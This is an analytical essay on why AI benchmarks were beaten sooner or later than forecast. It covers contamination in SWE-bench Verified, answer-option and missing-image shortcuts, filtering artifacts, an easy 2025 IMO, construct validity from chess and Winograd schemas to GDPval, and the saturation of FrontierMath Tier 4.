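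Faults like these lower the score of a model that has never seen the answer, but a model that has memorized the original fix may supply the missing name or meet the extra requirement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

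Suppose a model can solve 90% of the 418 tasks without known faults. If it fails all 82 faulty tasks, it scores about 75% overall. A second model with the same skill has also memorized enough to pass 31 of the faulty tasks, so it scores about 81%. Memorization adds six points, but both scores are still below the 90% that the models achieve on the fair tasks. Once the best models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, further gains come mostly from the faulty ones, where memorization helps more than skill.

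OpenAI also tested directly whether models had seen the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the official fixes and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, to try to get them to reveal details that GPT-5 hadn't given them. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash did so down to the line numbers of the change. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points that added to their scores.

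The audit helps explain why the AI Digest survey's median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 was too high. A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score only 83.6%. Scores fell short of the forecast even though the benchmark was contaminated, so contamination doesn't always cause a benchmark to be beaten sooner than expected.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a major upgrade to its harness (the tools, test environment and spending limits) in February 2026 also raised scores significantly. Epoch AI deletes each project's later history before a test, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix. Finding the answer during the test gives a model the same advantage as having seen it in training, and testing on fresh tasks wouldn't detect this if they came with their later history.

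OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Pass rates on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated review classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, so a model that solved only the others could score at most 72.6%. The best model must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks. Memory or a lucky guess might explain this, but some tests also accepted incomplete fixes. Human reviewers called this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Faulty tests can therefore raise a score by accepting bad work, as well as lower it by rejecting good work.

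### Shortcuts

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without solving it if the wrong options look different from the right one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this by training a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark's data and tested it on another.

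| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro used a language model to increase MMLU's answer options from four to ten, which should have made guessing harder. But the extra options were so recognisable that a model trained on them did slightly better than on MMLU. Removing bad questions doesn't always help either. The trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up selection from the older benchmark HellaSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

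These results show how much a model could gain from the options, but models may gain less in an ordinary test. Before training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may not use the shortcut at all.

Some multiple-choice tests are hard to answer correctly without reading the questions. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reached this conclusion about school science exams after a model trained on only the answer options scored 38%.

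Evaluators can check a visual benchmark by removing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell them that anything was missing. The models often described the absent image in confident detail. On average, they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

That percentage overstates the problem, because it includes correct guesses. A model that scores 80% on a four-option test with images would score about 25% by guessing at random without them, which is almost a third of its original accuracy. Some medical questions also come with a written case history, which a good doctor would use too. Guessing and case histories don't as easily explain a further result from Asadi and colleagues, who trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray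 benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat the leading AI models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. A designer who relied on the human baseline would have wrongly concluded that the model could read X-rays better than a radiologist.

A model can score well without the image by using general knowledge or patterns in the test, and the two causes need different remedies. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divided a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each part. Any gain over the model's score before this training must come from patterns that the questions share.

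On VSI-Bench, which asks about the sizes and positions of objects in videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7%. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". On MMMU, a broad set of questions with images, training barely changed the text-only score, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Those correct answers probably came from its existing knowledge.

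Shortcuts can explain nearly all of a rise in scores. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions that followed the same templates as VSI-Bench but used other videos. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them, so most of the improvement can't have required learning to see better. They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. On the remaining questions, the same training raised the score by 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 without them. Removing 54% of questions at random left the difference between scores with and without videos unchanged on average, so the effect of the filtering came from which questions were removed and not just from having fewer.

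A shortcut that has always been in a test raises old and new scores alike. It can explain a *rise* only if models have become better at using it, which an evaluator can check by running the test without images on several generations of models. If the score without images stays flat while the full score rises, the shortcut can't explain the rise. Brown and colleagues found this pattern on VSI-Bench when they compared three sizes of one model that hadn't trained on similar questions. On MMMU, by contrast, switching to a larger language model, still without images, raised the score more than adding images did.

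A large difference between multiple-choice and open-ended scores is weaker evidence of a shortcut. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. Gemini scored 80.6% with the answer options and either 22.6% or 30.2% without them, depending on which language model marked the answers. But when another model matched each open-ended answer to the closest option, the score was 73.9%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from vague answers and strict marking.

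The same researchers had three AI agents search the videos without seeing the options, then showed them the options just before they answered. Across six benchmarks, this changed no agent's score by more than 3.4 points. The options evidently did little to help the agents find evidence, though the agents could still have used them to eliminate wrong answers at the end. On one of the six, LVBench, the researchers also had to correct 20.5% of the answer key, so errors in the key might have caused a low score there.

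### Filtering against current models

Designers who want a hard benchmark often test items on a current model and keep only those it fails. This also keeps items that the model failed by chance, so scores can rise after launch even if models have not improved.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate items. The current model always solves 600, never solves 200 and solves the other 200 half the time. She runs it once and removes every item it gets right. That leaves the 200 items it never solves and about 100 of those it solves half the time. Its score on these 300 items is 0% because she removed every item it solved. If she runs it again, it should solve about 50 of them and score 17%. Any equally capable model with the same strengths would also score about 17%.

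In general, if the model solves item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its expected score on a second run is about

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

The denominator is the expected number of items that survive the filter, and the numerator is the expected number of those that the model then solves. Items the model always or never solves add nothing to the numerator, so the whole increase comes from items it solves only some of the time.

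A model with different strengths would score higher, because it could solve some of the items that the first model never does. If it solved 40 of those 200, its score would be 30%. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, an essay by the blogger shash42, describes the extreme case, in which a designer keeps only the 30% of items that one model fails. A second, equally good model whose errors are completely independent will score 70% on those items. The essay notes that real models' errors are correlated, because some items are hard for all of them. The true figure should therefore usually lie between the two extremes.

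When a problem is near the limit of a model's ability, the model often solves it on some attempts and fails on others. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored 69% on the hardest problems of a 2025 American school contest, but solved each at least once in four attempts. A filter that used one attempt would have kept some of these problems as failures, although GPT-5 could solve them all. The sample had only four problems, so the 69% is a rough figure.

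Direct measurements of how far scores rebound after filtering are hard to find. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied a related method, which repeatedly removes items that simple classifiers can predict from a language model's internal representations. In most cases the first round removed more than half of the items, and filtering with a stronger model usually removed more. The choice of model therefore heavily affects the final test, but these results don't show how well an equally good model would score on it.

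Filtering also concentrates faulty items, because models usually fail a question whose recorded answer is wrong. If 50 of the designer's 1,000 items have wrong answers and all 50 are among those the model never solves, they make up 5% of the original set but 17% of the filtered one. A model that answered every filtered question correctly would then score only about 83%. Brand and Denain found the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified, where 35% of the unsolved tasks they examined were faulty, compared with their estimate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark. Filtering can therefore make scores level off too soon, as well as start rising too early.

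The early rise can look like a lot of progress. If the ECI grows by 15 points a year, going from 1% to 17% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.3 would normally take about eight months. In the example, the rise is immediate. But filtering can't explain a score of 80% or 90% unless the new model's errors are very different from the old one's.

The designer can find out before launch by running the filter model again on the items she kept. A second score near zero would rule out chance failures, and a similar score from an equally capable model not used in the filter would rule out a large effect from different strengths. She could also remove every item that the model solved in any of four attempts, which would leave only about 12 of the uncertain items and an expected score of 3% on a fifth attempt. If she filters only once, she could report the score from the second run as the starting point.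 The benchmark would then look easier, launching at 17% instead of 0%, but later rises would be better evidence of progress.

### An easy edition

Some tests use new problems each year, and one year's problems may suit AI unusually well. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That was just enough for a gold medal, which the XPT's forecasters had thought unlikely.

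Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the models' results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little new ability. Evan Chen, the American team's coach, rates Olympiad problems on a scale that runs up to 50 for the hardest. A typical exam has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated the five problems that the models solved in 2025 at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed at 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

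AI systems could already do work of this difficulty. In May, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. A year earlier, Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 2025 problem rated 25, using a harness that generated many solutions and picked the best.

The paper also had no problems with a difficulty between 25 and 50, so the result couldn't show where in that range the new models' ability lay. Sun and colleagues measured similar but less extreme gaps in other benchmarks.

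An evaluator can correct for an easy edition of a contest by looking at success rates for each level of difficulty. Epoch AI put problems from several contests on a single difficulty scale. The 2025 Olympiad had three problems rated 7, two rated 8 and one rated 9, and the gold-medal models solved all but the 9. On an exam with two problems at each level, the same success rates would give four solutions instead of five, or 28 points out of 42 instead of 35. That might not have won gold, though the cutoff varies each year with the contestants' scores.

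The correction is only as accurate as the ratings, which measure difficulty for people. The problem rated 5 was the easiest of the six for humans, but none of the publicly available models in one independent evaluation solved it. It needs some spatial intuition, and the experimental models used paragraphs of algebra in place of a one-sentence argument about a triangle. Epoch AI also gave a public version of Deep Think two problems from the 2024 Olympiad, rated 8 and 9. The model failed both in all ten attempts, although the stronger experimental version had solved both of the 2025 problems rated 8. With so few problems at each level, one more result can change an estimated success rate a great deal.

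The gold medals did show an advance in reliability. Each experimental model had only one chance to submit its answers, and its five proofs contained no logical gaps. Earlier systems had often come close on similar problems but made mistakes. Any forecaster who predicted that AI would still make too many mistakes for such a contest was wrong, even if the exam was easy.

An easy edition of an annual contest can bring a medal forward by a year, because a system that just misses a medal has to wait for the next exam. It can't explain continued success on exams of normal difficulty. If the 2025 models had also solved most problems rated 30 to 40 on earlier exams that weren't in their training data, the easy edition would have made little difference to the result.

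## Does beating a test fairly show the ability it was built to measure?

A model can earn a high score without leaked answers, shortcuts or an easy edition, and still lack the ability that people thought the test measured. This mismatch can explain why AI beat a benchmark earlier than expected. Designers who believe a test requires general intelligence will expect AI to beat it only once AI is generally intelligent. If a narrower skill is enough, AI can beat the test years sooner, even if the designers were right about the pace of progress.

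### From a score to an ability

If a model scores 90% on the contract-law test and nobody can find a leak or a trick, it can probably answer other questions of the same kind. Concluding that it understands contract law is riskier, because it may reach its answers with less understanding than a student would need. Concluding that it could do a lawyer's job is riskier still, because the test doesn't cover finding out what a client wants, noticing which documents are missing or negotiating with the other side.

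Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a test's results reflect what its designers want to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues reviewed more than 400 AI benchmarks and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. Unless the designers of a reasoning test define "reasoning", nobody can say whether a high score demonstrates it.

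How much a pass should raise our confidence depends heavily on how often a system without the ability would pass too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(ability | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Here *p* is the probability, before the test, that the system has the ability. A system with the ability passes with probability *a*, and a system without it passes with probability *b*. If *p* is 10%, *a* is 95% and *b* is 1%, a pass raises the probability that the system has the ability to 91%. If *b* is 50% instead, a pass raises it only to 17%.

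Examiners can roughly estimate *b* for human candidates because they have seen many people pass exams and then go to work. But people can only guess at *b* for a new kind of machine until such machines exist and someone tries them on other tasks.

### Chess

People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched through enormous numbers of positions and evaluated them with rules written for chess, and it couldn't do anything else. Evidently, the probability that a system without general intelligence could pass this test (*b*) was much higher than people had assumed.

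Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that chess was never believed to be essential to an intelligent machine, since most people play it badly and are no less intelligent for it. This shows only that intelligence doesn't require skill at chess, whereas interpreting a machine's win depends on whether it could play well without being intelligent. Deep Blue is better evidence on that question.

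### The Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to be harder to game. It used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the pronoun means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", it means the suitcase. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one version right and the other wrong, so it does no better than guessing. People get about 95% right, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

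Progress was sudden. At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems. In 2019, a language model called RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences after extra training on puzzles of this kind.

Some of those sentences were easier than their authors intended. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 can be solved by word association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" goes with roofs more than with trees. A system that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%. But simple word association can't explain RoBERTa's success. The model got 246 sentences right, so it must have solved at least 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

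Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped build the collection, had believed that a system able to solve the puzzles would have a reasonable amount of common sense. They had assumed that a machine must solve them the way people do, by using knowledge about suitcases, gratitude or the cost of college. But language models trained on huge amounts of text could pick the right noun without showing that they could use such knowledge anywhere else. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, argues that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning.

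Other researchers put more blame on how the test was made and scored. In a 2021 analysis quoted by Kocijan and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues attribute the apparent progress to lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences, and knowledge that leaked in from the training text. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the models' performance fell considerably. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the puzzles to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It concludes that both had weaknesses a system could exploit without human-level intelligence.

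Davis and his co-authors doubt that fixing the flaws in the puzzles would solve the problem. They suspect that no collection of short items of a single kind can test common sense, because developers can always train a system for that kind of item. They suggest longer tasks with free-form answers, such as reading a document and answering questions about it, even though these are harder to mark.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI sees more value in the result. He said on the organization's podcast that solving the puzzles was probably a meaningful sign that computers were becoming fluent in human language, and that their lack of fluency had been a major obstacle to making AI useful. His colleague Tom Adamczewski replied that if AI had stopped improving at the level where it did well on the puzzles, the world would have changed very little. Burnham thought that even AI stuck at GPT-4's level would have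 been one of the most important technologies of the decade.

Adamczewski and Burnham were partly talking about different systems. GPT-4 came out more than three years after RoBERTa's result and could do far more. Adamczewski is probably right about the models of 2019, which few people outside research had any use for. Burnham's argument is stronger if we treat RoBERTa's score as an early sign of where language models were heading. The same general approach, training on large amounts of text, produced both the 2019 result and the chatbots that followed, whereas Deep Blue's chess rules led to nothing comparable.

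### GDPval and office work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, comes much closer to ordinary work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing a price quotation and designing a piece of factory equipment (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own solutions. Other professionals then compared a model's work with the human's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

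The researchers hoped to measure AI's economic relevance before companies adopted it widely. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

Adamczewski said on the podcast that GDPval had not succeeded as a leading indicator of automation, because its scores didn't seem to match productivity statistics. The tasks are partly why. Each prompt supplies the necessary context and files and calls for one finished piece of work. GDPval leaves out tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem,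 GPT-5 did worse. It had the most trouble working out the missing context, which is often a large part of an office job.

Even on GDPval's own tasks, a good score saves less time than it seems to. GPT-5 finished them about 90 times as fast as the experts, but someone still has to check its work and redo it when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the expected time as

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

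where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time an expert needs to review the result, *w* the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and *H* the time an expert needs to do the task alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and *w* was 39%. The total is 360 minutes, so using the model made the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

Working with the model saves time only if *w* is above about 28%. With the same working and review times, a *w* of 74% would make the expert about 1.8 times as fast. Even a perfect model would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. A model could therefore saturate GDPval without producing a gain close to 90-fold, unless people checked its work faster or stopped checking it.

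The estimate is rough. It leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work, which makes the model look worse than it should, and the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which makes it look better. Graders judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing submissions would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer.

Models may be able to do a job even if companies are slow to automate it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change how they operated. Productivity statistics alone can't show whether companies are slow to adopt the models or the test leaves out the difficult parts of the job.

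Other benchmarks provide a more direct check. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, mostly multimedia work such as animation and product design, that took people an average of 29 hours each. Soon after GDPval appeared, Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reported that AI agents could complete fewer than 2.5% of these projects, and that the freelance market had changed little since generative AI arrived. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Slow adoption can't have been the main obstacle, at least for that kind of work.

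Project length probably explains only part of the difference. APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, has tasks that take people about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval. Yet its best score in February was only 30%. One reason may be that its tasks come with folders full of irrelevant files. But the test's creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, and Brand and Burnham suspect that an awkward harness lowered the models' scores.

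OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, a follow-up with longer assignments. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than the model it replaced. The test is internal, so outsiders can't check how closely it resembles real jobs.

### How much should GPQA have changed the world?

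Adamczewski made a similar complaint about GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer such questions to have "much, much bigger effects" on the economy and society than people saw when models were scoring around 50%. He accepts that he was naive, but he thinks many people made the same mistake. He suspects a pattern in which designers try to measure some broad ability, AI does very well on the test, and the practical benefits turn out smaller than the designers had hoped. Long, complicated work may be very hard to capture in a benchmark.

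Burnham replied that people expect too much from benchmarks. A high GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions like those on the test, but not how much it would help a working scientist. The same applies to GDPval, whose name he thinks misled people. Its tasks are self-contained office assignments, and he said that in his own work, models had become much better at such assignments over the past year.

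Adamczewski agreed in principle but asked what counts as a similar task. A chemistry exam question may closely resemble GPQA, while a chemist's question about a failed experiment resembles it less, and there is no obvious cutoff. Burnham's rule keeps people from claiming too much, but it doesn't help much with the predictions they most want to make. He thinks designers should therefore choose tasks that matter in themselves. For example, a correct solution to an unsolved problem that mathematicians care about is valuable whether or not the model can do anything else.

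Burnham also disputed that the effects had been small. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and AI companies' revenue has grown quickly, so people who expected high scores to matter may have correctly predicted the size of the change but not its form or timing.

This doesn't refute Adamczewski's point, which concerned AI's effects when models scored about 50%, because much of the investment and revenue came later, with better models. Investment also reflects what people expect from AI more than what it has already done. Revenue is better evidence, since customers presumably pay because they find the products useful, and even the optimistic forecasters in the AI Digest survey underestimated it. Together, the two arguments suggest that GPQA scores were a poor guide to the immediate effects of the models that achieved them, but a fair sign that something important was coming.

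### Are critics moving the goalposts?

People often accuse AI's critics of calling a test too easy only after AI has beaten it. According to this charge, critics dismissed chess as mere search after Deep Blue won, and working out what pronouns refer to as mere statistics after RoBERTa's result. No result could persuade critics who respond this way to every success.

But people can have good reasons to change their minds about a test. Once a machine passes, they can learn something about *b* in the formula above by studying how it passed and trying it on other tasks. For example, seeing a chess program that can't do anything else is a good reason to stop believing that chess requires general intelligence.

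A critic who doubts that an AI system has the ability a test was built to measure needs evidence besides the fact that the system passed. The critic should be able to name something else that the ability should make possible and that the system fails to do. Kocijan and colleagues had such evidence, because the language models of their day often gave nonsensical answers to simple questions. Those examples are now several years old and are weak evidence about current models, so anyone making the same criticism today needs new ones.

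A test's own features can also provide evidence independent of scores. In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with a special harness, the foundation that runs the test denied that this proved artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, its reason was that the puzzle environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. The environments were like this before any model did well, so the objection doesn't depend on the result.

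Enthusiasts can move the goalposts too, by making larger claims for a test once AI has passed it. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. His suggestion can be checked against OpenAI's charter, which had already defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate workflows with several steps. That score is closer to what the charter describes than a puzzle score is, though it isn't a comparison with human workers.

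### Saying in advance what a score would show

The best protection against both kinds of shifting is to write down, before the result is known, what a score would and wouldn't show. The contract-law test's designers might announce: "If a model scores 85% without a search tool, we expect commercial lawyers to accept at least 70% of its contract reviews without correction, in a blind trial on their own files. We don't expect law firms to employ fewer lawyers." If a model reaches 85% and the lawyers accept only 40% of its reviews, the test was a worse guide to this work than its designers thought. If they accept 75%, a critic who had agreed to the statement can't easily dismiss the score.

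Several people raised objections to the Winograd schemas years before AI solved them, so they did not invent those objections in response to the result. In an email to Davis in February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would solve the puzzles with clever brute-force techniques and get no closer to understanding language. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether they would really be convinced that a system was intelligent if it passed. In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested that systems should also have to explain their answers.

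Kocijan and colleagues say these critics turned out to be right, but Hofstadter was only partly right. He expected tricks aimed at one narrow kind of sentence. RoBERTa did have extra training on such puzzles, but most of its ability came from general training on text, which later worked for many other tasks. The list of critics is also selective, because it includes people whose warnings came true but doesn't show how many similar warnings about other tests proved wrong.

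The designers had also said in advance that success would show common sense. When they later withdrew that claim, they admitted their own mistake, so their verdict is more credible than the same verdict from someone who had always dismissed the test.

On the day it released GDPval, OpenAI said in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down, and that the test doesn't cover revising a draft after feedback. Critics who say GDPval can't show that AI could do whole jobs are therefore repeating a limitation OpenAI had already stated. Still, the test's name and stated aim encouraged a broader reading. In a later version of their GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues added "digital knowledge-work" to the abstract's description of the tasks.

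Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems score high on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, workers will spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents. They don't expect AI systems with such scores to take over whole professions. They made this prediction rather late for GDPval, where the best score was already 74%, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index was only 4%, so they committed to an interpretation of high scores before there were any.

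Anyone could check that prediction by recording how workers spend their time as scores rise. Brand and Burnham also say that progress on the benchmarks will "correlate with real utility", which is much harder to refute because almost any benefit from AI would fit. They don't say at what score the change should appear or how much time workers should save, so people could disagree even about whether the more specific prediction came true.

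Such checks don't have to be expensive. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher proposes picking tasks that people regularly do at work and periodically testing how well AI handles them. He began with his own job. His judgement is subjective and his tasks cover very little of the economy, but he can predict which of them a model with a given benchmark score will be able to do, and then test that prediction.

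## What happened to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI?

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI both have detailed records, so they are good cases for testing the explanations discussed so far. In July 2025 the best model solved about one in sixteen of FrontierMath's hardest problems, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. On the newest version of ARC-AGI, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months, and a different harness raised it to 99.9% the same day.

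### How mathematicians wrote FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI and asked for 300 problems with unpublished solutions, according to Scientific American. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first set, and experts reviewed the problems. The problems fall into three tiers, ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems that can take an expert weeks to solve.

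Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań, wrote a problem for FrontierMath's Tier 4. He told Research in Poland (2025) that Epoch AI wanted a completely new problem and that he put everything he had learned in his career into it.

During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the current limit as one million tokens per problem. The model then submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer checks the answer. The model doesn't have to prove its answer, which makes marking easy, but it can score a point with an argument that a mathematician would reject, provided the final number is right.

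### What the mathematicians expected

The first models that Epoch AI tested on FrontierMath solved less than 2% of the problems, although they scored above 90% on older mathematics tests (The Decoder, *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*). Terence Tao expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years" (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). This is vague, but it is the closest that any of the mathematicians who saw the problems came to a dated forecast.

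Epoch AI also interviewed Tao, Timothy Gowers, Richard Borcherds and the Olympiad coach Evan Chen about AI and mathematical research in general. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. Tao didn't expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years.

They had specific reasons for caution. Tao pointed out that many research areas have only a dozen or so relevant papers, which gives a model little to learn from. Mathematicians also publish finished proofs without the failed attempts, so training data rarely shows how an expert recovers from a bad idea. Epoch AI noted that one possible way around this was to train models by reinforcement learning to find and fix mistakes in their own reasoning. OpenAI had just begun to do this with o1.

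### The first three tiers

In December 2024, a month after Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, OpenAI said that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%, then later reported about 19%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for such differences. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or allowed more computation. It also tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290, and it changed the model between the announcement and the release. So the early jump was partly due to how OpenAI ran the test, but even 10% was far above the 2% of a few months before.

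By October 2025 the best score on a single run of FrontierMath was 29%. Greg Burnham counted every problem that any model had ever solved on any run, which came to 57% of the benchmark (*Epoch AI's Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025). He argued that if a model can find the right ideas even once, later models will probably find them reliably. A rise from 29% to 57% could therefore come from reliability alone, while a score well above 57% would require models to solve problems that no earlier model had solved.

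Burnham also ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems on an average attempt and 46% at least once. A second attempt added about 5 points, but going from 16 attempts to 32 added only 1.5. He then gave GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, but it solved none. He estimated that all existing models together would solve less than 70% of the problems, even with unlimited attempts. Allowing for faults in up to 10% of the problems, he concluded that about 20% were probably beyond those models.

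### Tier 4 in fourteen months

Scores rose faster on the hardest tier. The first four rows of the table show results on the original problems, and the last two show results on the set that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
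| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

Wolf reported the first score, and the next three come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives the score for Claude Fable 5. The last is from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which puts the best score at launch slightly lower, at about 5%. It adds that Astra later solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

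In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit in its FrontierMath harness tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The change probably mattered little at the time. GPT-5 had hit the old limit on only 3% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and its score rose from 25% to 29% with the new one. Epoch AI also tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems there, using web search, and six in Epoch AI's own harness. The two sets of six were not identical, so chance or the harness could easily move a score on 48 problems by several percentage points.

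Web search can also make a problem easier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that no model had solved before, and it seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed, so the problem was easier than the author had believed. The rules allow such searches, and finding relevant papers is a useful research skill. A related model, GPT-5.4, solved a problem by Naskręcki in one of ten further runs, about six months after he had described how much effort he put into writing problems for the tier.

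### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch AI first estimated that about 7% of FrontierMath problems were faulty. In May 2026 it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Human experts had reviewed these problems, so the better models of 2026 apparently found many mistakes the experts had missed.

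A model is very unlikely to match a wrong recorded answer by luck, so the errors in FrontierMath's answer key made the benchmark look harder than it was and delayed its saturation.

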